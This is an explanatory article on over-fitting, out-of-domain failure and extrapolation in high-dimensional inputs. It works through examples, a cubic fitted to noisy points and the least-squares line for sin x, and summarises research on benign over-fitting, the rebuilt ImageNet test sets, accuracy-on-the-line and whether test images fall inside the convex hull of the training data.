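# Over-fitting, extrapolation beyond the training domain, and the sensitivity of models with high-dimensional inputs

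## What do over-fitting, training domain and input dimension mean?

A model over-fits when it learns features of its training data that do not hold for new data. It then does well on the training examples and worse on others. This can happen to a curve fitted to a handful of measurements or to a neural network that classifies photographs. Models of images and sound also take many thousands of numbers as input, and a slight change to all of them may change the output a great deal or hardly at all, which is hard to predict. Both problems limit what anyone can conclude from a good test result.

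### Training, testing and noise

In supervised learning, a developer collects examples, each with an input and its correct output (the label). An algorithm then searches for a function that turns the inputs into the labels by adjusting numbers in the function, called parameters. A loss function scores each prediction, for instance by the square of its distance from the label, and the algorithm changes the parameters to reduce the average loss over the examples. The training error is the average loss that remains at the end.

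A low training error is easy to get and is weak evidence that a model will predict new cases well. The textbook section *Learning Issues* describes two learners for a yes-or-no question. One answers "no" only for the negative examples in the training set, and the other answers "yes" only for the positive examples. Both have a training error of zero, but they disagree about every case outside the training set. The data cannot show which is better, so a preference between them has to come from an assumption about what sort of function is likely. The textbook calls such assumptions inductive bias.

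Labels and measurements also contain noise, meaning variation that the recorded inputs cannot explain, either because the process is partly random or because it depends on something nobody recorded. *Overfitting*, from the same textbook, gives the example of a website that ranks restaurants by average rating. Restaurants with a single five-star rating will top the list, because a restaurant with hundreds of ratings almost never averages exactly five. Each rating depends partly on quality and partly on luck, and an average based on only one rating fits the luck too.

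The usual safeguard is to hold some examples back from training. The average loss on this test set estimates the in-domain error, which is the average loss over unlimited new examples from the same source as the training data. *Generalization*, a chapter of another textbook, explains that the estimate is sound because the developer fixes the function before testing it, so measuring its error only requires estimating an average. Training error is not a sound estimate in the same way, because the parameters depend on the examples used to measure it. If a classifier's true error rate is 5%, its error rate on 10,000 new images will usually be within about half a percentage point of that. This holds as long as nobody has used the test set to choose between models, so developers keep a separate validation set for that purpose.

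The training domain is the range of inputs and conditions that the training data represent. Its edges are often vague. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs will probably work on colour ones, but cannot label a fish correctly if its training data included no fish. The error rate on data from outside the domain is called the out-of-domain error, and it varies with how those data differ from the training data.

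Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule connecting input to output stays the same, from concept shift, in which the rule changes. Most mathematical guarantees cover neither. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), for example, defines both kinds of shift but then treats only new data from the training distribution. *Generalization* points out that any generalization from one distribution to another requires strong assumptions about how the two are related.

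Over-fitting has two senses that people often confuse. In the narrow sense, a model over-fits when it learns features of its training data that do not hold for new data from the same source. The broad sense also covers features that fail to hold only for data from outside the training domain. People dispute whether this should be called over-fitting, but some teaching material uses the term in a way that is close to the broad sense. Google's *Overfitting*, a page from a machine-learning course, lists unrepresentative training data among the common causes.

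### A cubic and a line

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is y = x, and someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with a small error each time, getting 0.1, 0.9, 2.1 and 2.9. They then fit two models to these points.

One is a cubic, y = a + bx + cx² + ex³. It has four parameters, so it can pass through all four points exactly. The observations give four equations:

- a = 0.1
- a + b + c + e = 0.9
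- a + 2b + 4c + 8e = 2.1
- a + 3b + 9c + 27e = 2.9

The only solution is a = 0.1, b = 1/3, c = 0.6, e = −2/15. The training error is zero.

The other model is the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest total squared error. The averages of x and y are both 1.5. If we multiply each point's deviation from the average in x by its deviation from the average in y and add up the products, we get 4.8. The squared deviations in x add up to 5, so the slope is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96 and the intercept is 1.5 − 0.96 × 1.5 = 0.06. The line misses all four observations, two of them by 0.12.

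Between 0 and 3 the models differ little in accuracy. The cubic differs from the truth by 0.1 − 2x/3 + 0.6x² − 2x³/15, which is largest in size near x = 0.74 and x = 2.26 and never exceeds 0.12. The line is never off by more than 0.06. A tester would need many new measurements from this range, each with an error of about 0.1, to see that the line is better. But at x = 6 the cubic gives 0.1 + 2 + 21.6 − 28.8 = −5.1, and the line gives 0.06 + 5.76 = 5.82.

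| x | True value | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.46 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.90 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.86 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.82 | −5.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.66 | −69.90 |

The cubic's prediction at any x is a weighted sum of the four observations, so large weights magnify measurement errors. At x = 6 the weights are −10, 36, −45 and 20. They add up to 1, but an error of 0.1 in the third observation alone moves the prediction by 4.5. The four errors here, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, are the worst case for their size because every contribution is negative, and together they lower the prediction by 11.1. With random signs the typical miss would be about 6, which is still large. For the line the weights are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, and the same four errors shift its prediction by only 0.18.

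An error that is harmless inside the training range can become large outside it, and tests inside the range may give little warning. This is the simplest case of extrapolation, because with a single input number, "outside" means below the smallest training input or above the largest. The rule y = x still holds at x = 6, so the fault lies with the model. The line predicts well there because the true relationship is a line, not merely because a line is simple. If the true curve had flattened out after x = 3, the line would have gone wrong too. *Overfitting* notes that every polynomial except a constant goes to plus or minus infinity as x grows, which is almost never what the modeller wants.

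### Images and recordings as lists of numbers

The input dimension, d, is how many numbers make up one input. It was 1 for the cubic, but it is much larger for images and sound. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has one brightness value per pixel, so d = 28 × 28 = 784. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so at 224 by 224 pixels, d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. A sound recording is a series of air pressure measurements. At 16 kHz there are 16,000 measurements per second, so a ten-second recording has d = 160,000.

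Each such input is a single point in a space with d axes, and a training set is a very sparse set of points in that space. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) calculate in *Mathematics of Data Science* that a grid with points 0.01 apart along each axis needs about 100 points to cover an interval of length one and 10 billion to cover a cube in five dimensions. The same calculation for the small grey image gives a 1 followed by 1,568 zeros, far more than the number of images in any collection of photographs. *Learning Issues* concludes that hardly any image lies between other images in every dimension at once, so the notion of "inside the range" from the cubic example no longer works and "outside" needs a new definition. The textbook also explains that the problem is less severe than these numbers suggest, because many of the dimensions do not matter much, and changing one pixel does not change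 what a picture shows.

A perturbation is a change added to an input. A random perturbation comes from chance, like hiss on a recording, while a worst-case perturbation is chosen to change the output as much as possible. Two common measures of a perturbation's size are the L2 size, which is its straight-line length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the L-infinity size, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. Sensitivity is how much the output changes for a given small change in the input.

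A model that takes the input (p, q, r) and returns 2p − q + 2r outputs 1.5 at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The perturbation (0.02, −0.01, 0.02) has an L2 size of √(0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.03 and an L-infinity size of 0.02. Adding it to the input raises the output to 1.59, a change of 0.09, or three times the perturbation's L2 size. The perturbation (−0.01, 0.02, 0.02) has the same size by both measures but does not change the output, because −0.02 − 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.

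The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. The perturbation that raised the output to 1.59 is the worst case for an L2 size of 0.03, because its entries are in proportion to the model's coefficients. If the limit is instead an L-infinity size of 0.02, the worst case is (0.02, −0.02, 0.02), and the output changes by 0.10. A sensitivity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure of size it uses and whether the perturbation was random or worst-case. The choice of measure matters more for long inputs. Adding 0.01 to every number in the 224 by 224 colour image is a change of L-infinity size 0.01, but its L2 size is about 3.9. When a small worst-case perturbation makes a model give a wrong answer, researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

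### Exact fits that still predict well

Passing exactly through noisy points is not enough to explain the cubic's failure, as another function fitted to the same four observations shows. This function is the least-squares line with a spike added at each observation, 0.002 wide and just tall enough to reach it. It has zero training error, but it differs from the line on only 0.2% of the range from 0 to 3, so its in-domain error is practically the same as the line's. At x = 6 it predicts 5.82, just as the line does.

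Benign over-fitting means fitting noisy training data exactly while still having low in-domain error. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts it with catastrophic over-fitting, in which the model also matches every training point but its predictions are wrong everywhere else. Interest in benign over-fitting arose because researchers had trained standard neural networks to match every label in an image collection, including a considerable share of wrong ones, and the networks still classified new images fairly well.

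In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this can happen in a much simpler model, which multiplies each input number by one parameter and adds up the results. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many choices of parameters fit the data exactly, and they studied the choice with the smallest L2 size. Its predictions come close to those of the best possible linear rule only if the inputs vary slightly in many more directions than there are examples. The noise is then spread over those directions, and because new inputs from the same source also vary little in them, it has little effect on the predictions.

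Bartlett and colleagues also show that, up to constant factors, noise increases the expected error by the noise variance times k/n + n/R. Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of important directions, meaning the few in which the inputs vary a lot, and R is roughly an effective count of the remaining directions. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and an R of 100,000, the multiplier is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With an R of only 2,000, the second term alone is 0.5. The theorem is about linear regression, and Bartlett and colleagues say that its assumptions do not hold for neural networks, even very wide ones that behave almost linearly in their parameters.

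Double descent is a related pattern in how in-domain error changes with model size. In many modern models, error falls as parameters are added, rises as the model begins to fit noise, and falls again past the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough capacity to fit the training data exactly. The classical view includes only the first fall and the rise. The cubic is at the threshold because it has four parameters and four observations, so it has only one exact fit, good or bad. A larger model has many exact fits, and a training procedure that favours small parameters can find a smoother one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that simple linear models reproduce both benign over-fitting and double descent, so neither is unique to neural networks.

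A model with a perfect score on the training data can therefore have either a low or a high in-domain error, and the only way to find out which is to test it on held-out data. Even benign over-fitting is harmless only on new data from the same source. In Bartlett and colleagues' setting, the noise does no harm because it lies along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. Their theorem does not guarantee a low error on an input that moves a long way along one of those directions.

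## Is failure outside the training domain a form of over-fitting?

People who disagree about this question often agree on the facts but define over-fitting differently. One definition is based on why a model fails, and the other only on whether it fails.

### Two definitions

Statisticians usually define over-fitting by its cause, which is that a model's parameters reflect the noise in one sample. *What you see may not be what you get* (2004), an introduction for medical researchers, describes it as "capitalizing on the idiosyncrasies of the sample at hand" and warns that over-fitted models will fail to replicate in future samples. This is the narrow sense of the term, if "future samples" means new draws from the same population.

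The textbook section *Overfitting* defines over-fitting more broadly, as basing predictions on regularities that appear in the training examples but not in the test examples "or in the world from which the data is taken". This definition is close to the statistical one if that world is only the population the developer sampled, but it covers nearly every failure outside the training domain if the world includes every input the model may receive in use. The wider reading seems more likely, because the textbook also mentions correlations absent from the problem domain as a whole.

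Tsotsos and Luo (2021), in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, go further and treat poor generalization and over-fitting as the same thing. They study gaps in training data, which they call selection bias. One of their examples is a set of photographs all lit from the same position. Even if every photograph were sharp and every label correct, the data would not show how the objects look when lit from elsewhere.

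The best argument for the broad definition is that users care much more about whether a learned regularity holds where they apply the model than whether it holds for the population the developer sampled. The boundary of that population is also often arbitrary, because two teams can follow the same instructions for collecting photographs and produce measurably different collections.

The narrow definition has the practical advantage of picking out a single mechanism with a known test and known treatments. Developers detect over-fitting in this sense by comparing training error with error on held-out data, and reduce it with more data from the same source, a simpler model or a penalty on large parameters. Someone who calls every out-of-domain failure over-fitting may expect the same test and treatments to work for all of them.

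They do not always work. Suppose the true relation is y = sin x, with x in radians, and someone measures y without error at many points between 0 and 0.3. The model y = x is never off by more than 0.005 in this range, but at x = 3 it gives 3 when the true value is 0.14, an error of 2.86. Fitting the slope by least squares gives 0.991, which only reduces the error at x = 3 to 2.83. There was no noise to fit, and a line with one adjustable parameter has no spare capacity when there are many observations.

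The usual treatments for over-fitting do not help here. More measurements between 0 and 0.3 would only confirm the line. A simpler model, the best constant, happens to be nearly right at x = 3, but it is off by 0.85 at x = 1.5, where the line is off by 0.50. A more complicated model, the curve x − x³/6, is off by only 0.06 at x = 1.5, and adding the term x⁵/120 reduces the error at x = 3 to 0.38. This works only because the measurements are exact. Between 0 and 0.3 the cubic term is never larger than 0.0045, so measurement errors of 0.1, like those in the earlier example of a cubic and a line, would hide it.

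The line over-fits by the broad definition, because it expresses a regularity that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. But *Overfitting* also divides test error into bias (the model is of the wrong kind), variance (there is too little data to estimate the model well) and noise. The line fails because of bias, whereas over-fitting in the narrow sense comes from variance. The broad definition is consistent, but it groups together failures that have opposite remedies.

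### Four causes of out-of-domain failure

Fitting noise can cause a model to fail outside its training domain, and it explains why the earlier cubic failed. A wrong functional form can also cause this failure, as with the line and sin x.

A third possibility is that several rules fit the training data equally well. Suppose each input has two numbers, u and v, which are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is u. The rules "return u" and "return v" both have zero error on the training data, as does any weighted average of the two. The choice with the smallest parameters is 0.5u + 0.5v. If a new input has u = 1 and v = −1, that rule gives 0, but the right answer is 1. More data with u equal to v would not reveal the mistake.

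Researchers use two terms for this problem. Shortcut learning means that a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Underspecification means that the training data and the in-domain test do not determine which of several rules a model will learn, although the rules give different predictions outside the domain.

In *Generalization in neural networks*, Rohlfs (2022) tested 12 networks on two computer-generated pictures of lions, one in the savannah and one on a city street. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose lions are almost all in natural settings or zoos. All 12 recognized the lion in the savannah, but only six recognized the one in the city. The other six labelled it as a chow chow or a Tibetan mastiff, in one case with 89.5% confidence. Rohlfs attributes the errors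 to the networks' use of background cues such as grass. One pair of pictures cannot establish that, because the two lions may differ in other ways, but the split does show that networks trained for the same task can behave differently on an unusual input.

In a larger-scale study of medical images, *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from another hospital, which used different staining and imaging methods. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained when they averaged the results for each kind of model over ten training runs. Underspecification would explain this spread. Miller and colleagues also suspect that many images are near-duplicates from the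 same slide, which would make the effective test set smaller and the results more erratic.

The fourth cause is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and answer. *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Hao, Lin et al., 2024) describes a model that predicts men's weight from their height, trained in one country and used in another where men are taller. If weight depends on height in the same way in both countries, only the inputs have changed, and a good enough model could still be right. If men in the second country were also heavier at the same height, no model that uses height alone could be right in both countries.

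| Cause | Does an in-domain test reveal it? | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted noise | Often, but the error may be small there | More data from the same source, or a simpler model |
| Wrong functional form | Not if the form fits well in the domain | Knowledge of the true form, or data from outside |
| Several rules fit the data | No | Examples on which the rules disagree |
| Changed relation | No | Labelled data from the new domain, or further inputs |

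Only fitting noise is over-fitting in the statistical sense. Using a line for sin x and relying on v are over-fitting in the broad sense. Failure caused by a change in the relation hardly counts even in the broad sense, since the model may have learned the relation in its training domain perfectly.

### A bound on out-of-domain error

A theoretical result from Ben-David and colleagues splits out-of-domain error in a different way. It concerns a classifier, h, that a training algorithm has picked from some set of possible classifiers:

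out-of-domain error of h ≤ in-domain error of h + D + λ

A test on held-out data estimates the in-domain error. D measures the distance between the two domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the set, between how often the pair disagrees in the training domain and how often it disagrees in the new one. Estimating D requires inputs from both domains but no labels.

The last term, λ, is the irreducible disagreement. It is the smallest sum of the error rates in the training domain and the new domain that any single classifier in the set achieves. λ is large if the relation between input and answer has changed, or if no function in the set fits both domains. Estimating λ requires labels from the new domain.

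The proof is short. Let g be the classifier with the smallest sum.

1. Wherever h is wrong in the new domain, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. So the out-of-domain error of h is at most g's error there plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most D higher than the rate in the training domain.
3. In the training domain, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their in-domain errors.

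These add up to the in-domain error of h plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of g's two errors. With an in-domain error of 2%, a D of 30% and a λ of 3%, the out-of-domain error is at most 35%, and could be zero.

The example with u and v shows that the bound can be the same for a rule that works in the new domain and one that fails. Suppose the task is now to give the sign of u, the set contains the rules "sign of u" and "sign of v", and the two signs always agree in training and always differ in the new domain. Then λ is zero, because "sign of u" is right everywhere, but D is 100%, because the rules never disagree in training and always disagree in the new domain. The bound therefore allows both rules an error of 100% in the new domain, although the actual error is zero for "sign of u" and 100% for "sign of v".

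A larger set of classifiers can lower λ, because it is more likely to contain one that works in both domains, but it can only raise D, because there are more pairs to compare. The bound may therefore guarantee nothing for large neural networks. Hao and colleagues also point out that practitioners repeatedly find that larger networks do better out of domain, which bounds of this kind cannot explain. No single term in the bound measures over-fitting. Fitting noise can raise the in-domain error, but the cubic's in-domain error was small. Its failure would be reflected in D, because two cubics that nearly agree between 0 and 3 can be far apart at x = 6.

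### The rebuilt test sets

It can be hard to tell whether new data come from outside the training domain. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, they took 2,000 new pictures from the same larger collection as the original. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they took 10,000 pictures uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and hired online workers to check them with nearly the same instructions.

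Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% |

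Chance could not explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the random error in an accuracy figure is at most about one point either way. A more worrying possibility was that developers had over-fitted to the old test sets. They had spent almost ten years comparing models on the same images, so they might have kept design choices that suited only those images.

If repeated tuning had over-fitted models to the original test, later models, which came after more tuning, should have gained less on the new test than on the original. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. An extra point of accuracy on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is strong evidence against over-fitting that grew worse over the years, though Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it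 does not exclude an equal penalty for every model.

Their preferred explanation is a small distribution shift. For each candidate ImageNet picture, they recorded the share of workers who selected it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets with different average shares, all using correctly labelled pictures from the same pool. With an average share of 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. With 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and with 93% it was 2.1 points higher. Changing this one detail of how pictures were selected therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 found that the new pictures that were hardest for the models were not significantly harder for people.

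Rohlfs interprets much the same data as over-fitting. He measures over-fitting as accuracy on the training images minus accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and finds gaps of 19.6 to 32.6 points for his 12 networks. This measure combines two drops in accuracy. ResNeXt-101, for example, scored 95.5% on its training images, 79.3% on the original held-out images and 67.5% on the rebuilt set. The first drop, of about 16 points, is over-fitting in the narrow sense. The second, of about 12 points, is between two sets of images that the network never trained on. Rohlfs suggests that this second drop comes from choices developers made while checking their models against the original held-out images. The drop is similar for all 12 networks, so it could be the constant penalty that Recht and colleagues could not rule out, but their three test sets show that picture selection alone can produce a gap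 of that size.

To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the images, Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 and had them classify the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test images. The networks' training gave no reason to expect higher accuracy on the original images. Accuracy still fell on the new images, but by less than it did for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on CIFAR-10, which is over-fitting in the broad sense, and part from the new images being harder for such networks.

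### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues also tested how far the regular pattern in the rebuilt test sets extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and measured each model's accuracy on data from its training domain and on shifted data. They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. R², which measures the fit, is 1 when all the points lie on the line.

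| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

Where the fit is close, in-domain accuracy predicts out-of-domain accuracy very well, even though the two differ. Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained others on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10, and all of them stayed close to the same line. A network trained on so few images should over-fit more in the narrow sense, and its in-domain accuracy is lower. But its accuracy on the shifted data is no lower than the line predicts, so the loss that all these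 models share out of domain must have another cause.

Such a line can arise in a simple mathematical model. Two classes of inputs form round clouds in d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. The probit of the new accuracy is then close to α/γ times the probit of the old one. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, whichever training method produced it.

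The random movement has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, including the direction the classifier uses. The largest likely deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If the movement is as long as the shifted clouds are wide, there is a 95% probability that the deviation on the probit scale is at most 0.27 for d = 100 and 0.007 for d = 150,528. These bounds assume that the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. If someone uses knowledge of the classifier to choose the direction, the line can disappear.

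Some ordinary shifts break the pattern too. The tissue samples show no clear line, and random noise added independently to each pixel value in the CIFAR-10 images gives an R² of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their mathematical model, which predicts a line if the shift leaves the relative variation in different directions unchanged.

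Models with higher in-domain accuracy can even be less accurate out of domain. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data and nuisance features, meaning inputs that have no bearing on the answer, can together cause this. For a linear classifier, they also prove that the out-of-domain error must be large under certain conditions on the noise and the nuisance features. A model can, for example, match wrong labels by giving weight to nuisance features, which does little harm until a shift changes those features. Fitting the noise then causes the out-of-domain failure, and both definitions of over-fitting apply.

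All the image models that Recht, Miller and Rohlfs tested date from 2021 or earlier, so their accuracies are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Pre-training on other data has also made it harder to say what is outside the training domain, as Miller and colleagues noted. In their tests, it moved models to a different line for the wildlife photographs but not for the satellite images.

### Benign over-fitting under distribution shift

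In the linear model of Bartlett and colleagues, over-fitting is benign when the noise is spread over very many directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Two papers from 2024 reach different conclusions about whether the noise stays harmless when the inputs shift.

*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, under covariate shift, in which only the distribution of the inputs changes. With the penalty set to zero, ridge regression gives the exact fit with the smallest parameters, the case that Bartlett and colleagues had analysed. Without a shift, the noise in n examples adds an error proportional to k/n + n/R, as before. Here k counts the major directions, in which the inputs vary a lot, and R counts the minor ones. Tang and colleagues show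 that a shift multiplies each term by the average growth in the inputs' variance over the corresponding directions. For the minor directions, this average gives more weight to those that varied more in training.

The earlier calculation, for 1,000 examples, gave 0.01 for each term. If the new inputs have the same variance in the major directions but 50 times as much in the minor ones, the second term rises to 0.5 and the total to 0.51. If the variance in the minor directions stays about the same or falls, over-fitting remains benign. Only the total variance in the minor directions matters, not how it is distributed among them.

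Tang and colleagues also constructed a case with a large shift in the minor directions, in which the error of ridge regression shrinks no faster than 1/√n, whatever the penalty. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many training examples. In the same case, the error of principal component regression shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, provided the true relation depends only on the major directions. This method finds the directions in which the training inputs vary most and fits a linear rule to those alone, so movement in other directions has little effect on the prediction.

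Hao and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with a different model, a network with one hidden layer. Its first set of weights is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the last set, and its output is a nonlinear function of the inputs. As the number of examples grows, the extra in-domain error from imperfect training goes to zero, but under the worst shift they allow, the extra out-of-domain error stays above a fixed level.

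The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the papers allow different shifts. Tang and colleagues call over-fitting benign only if the variance in the major directions grows by no more than a constant factor. Hao and colleagues allow that variance to grow in proportion to the number of examples, n. In Tang and colleagues' formula, such growth cancels the n in k/n, so the first term would no longer shrink as n rises.

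The papers also suggest different remedies. Principal component regression discards input directions, but Hao and colleagues found that a larger hidden layer helps. Part of the remaining error in their model is proportional to the input dimension divided by the number of hidden units, so doubling the hidden layer halves that part. Another part does not depend on layer size. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks has a similar effect to enlarging the layer. In their simulations with 40 training examples and 40 input numbers, the benefit of averaging became marginal once the hidden layer was large enough.

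## What do neural networks predict outside their training domain?

The training domain is easy to define when each input is a single number. For a colour photograph with 150,528 numbers, several definitions are possible, and one of them puts nearly every new photograph outside the domain. The definition matters because people often assume that a model is reliable within the range of its training data and unreliable beyond it.

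### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. It consists of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For the measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the hull is the interval from 0 to 3. For three points in a plane, it is a triangle. Under the convex-hull definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies in the hull of the training inputs and extrapolates when it lies outside. The interpolation threshold is a separate concept that concerns how closely a model fits its training labels.

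An input is outside the convex hull of the training data if some weighted sum of its numbers is larger than the same sum for every training input. The more numbers an input has, the more ways there are to weight them, and the more likely it is that at least one weighting gives a larger sum for that input than for any training input.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that new inputs with more than about 100 numbers practically never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988), about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N others tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below this threshold. At d = 42 the threshold is 2²¹/42, or about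 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10. At d = 784, the size of a small greyscale image, it has 116 digits.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it guarantees nothing at any particular d, and photographs do not fill a ball uniformly. The part of the statement about probability 1 also cannot hold as written. If the ball has radius 1, each of the N training points defines a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to that point. A new point outside all the smaller balls is also outside the hull, because a flat cut through it, at right angles to its line from the centre, has every training point on the centre's side. The hull therefore fits inside N balls of radius 1/2 or less, each with at most 1/2^d of the large ball's volume. A new point falls inside the hull with a probability of at most N/2^d, which is about one in 88 million for 50,000 points and d = 42.

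A threshold near 2^(d/2) applies to a different question, whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others. The chance of that is at most N²/2^d, which is small while N is well below 2^(d/2). The correction strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' case, because interpolation needs even more data than they claimed.

They also measured how often real test images fall inside the hull. They used 50,000 training images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and about a million from ImageNet. They turned every image into 512 numbers with a random linear projection, an untrained network or a network trained on ImageNet. They then picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

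| Images | Source of the 512 numbers | Inside, 10 numbers | Inside, 20 numbers | Inside, 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | Untrained network | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Untrained network | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
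| ImageNet | Random projection | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The share also fell roughly exponentially with the number of pixel values when they used the pixels directly, either keeping only a central patch or shrinking the picture. It was already negligible with far fewer pixel values than the full image has.

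Even if images vary in only a few independent ways, new images can still fall outside the convex hull of the training data, because the amount of data needed to keep them inside depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data on a single curve that bends through many dimensions. One number is enough to locate a point on the curve, but the amount of data needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. For data in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions made no difference.

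They conclude that networks in use are almost always extrapolating, and that being outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalize. The second conclusion follows from the first, because if practically every test image is outside the hull, including the ones a network classifies correctly, hull membership cannot be used to predict which images the network will get right.

### Distance and support

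Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but argues that the hull should be measured in a different space. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs it, on the outputs of those units. When he fed the reconstructed outputs back into the original network, eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. Nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training images in these compressed spaces, while about half did with 16 numbers.

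In the hidden layer itself, most test images still lie outside the convex hull of the training images. A nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point into or out of the hull, as an example with two units shows. Each unit responds most strongly to a different value of one underlying quantity. As the quantity moves from one training value to another, the two responses trace a curve. The intermediate values lie between the training values on the original scale, but in the space of responses they lie off the line segment joining the two training points, which is the hull of those points.

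The measurements in the two papers agree quite well. Balestriero and colleagues found 81% to 95% of test images inside the hull when each image was represented by 10 numbers, and 12% to 52% with 20, so the other paper's result of about half with 16 is unsurprising. The dispute is about which space should be used to judge extrapolation, and the hull definition does not specify one.

Bonnasse-Gahot also compared hull membership with the distance to the nearest training image, using the 16-number space. The networks classified test images closer to the training data more accurately, whether or not the images were inside the hull. In a regression that included both factors, distance contributed more, and the effect of hull membership was unreliable across networks and data sets. The main exception was a group of poorly performing networks on CIFAR-10, for which some measures of distance did not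 show this pattern. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiments do not show how well distance predicts accuracy after a distribution shift.

A third possible boundary is the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of inputs that the data source can produce. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside this set.

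Suppose all the training inputs lie on a circle. The centre of the circle is inside their convex hull, although the source never produces it and no training input is near it. A point on the circle that differs from every training input is outside the hull, even though it comes from the same source and may be very close to a training input. If the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs, hull membership therefore misclassifies both points, while support and distance to the training inputs classify them correctly.

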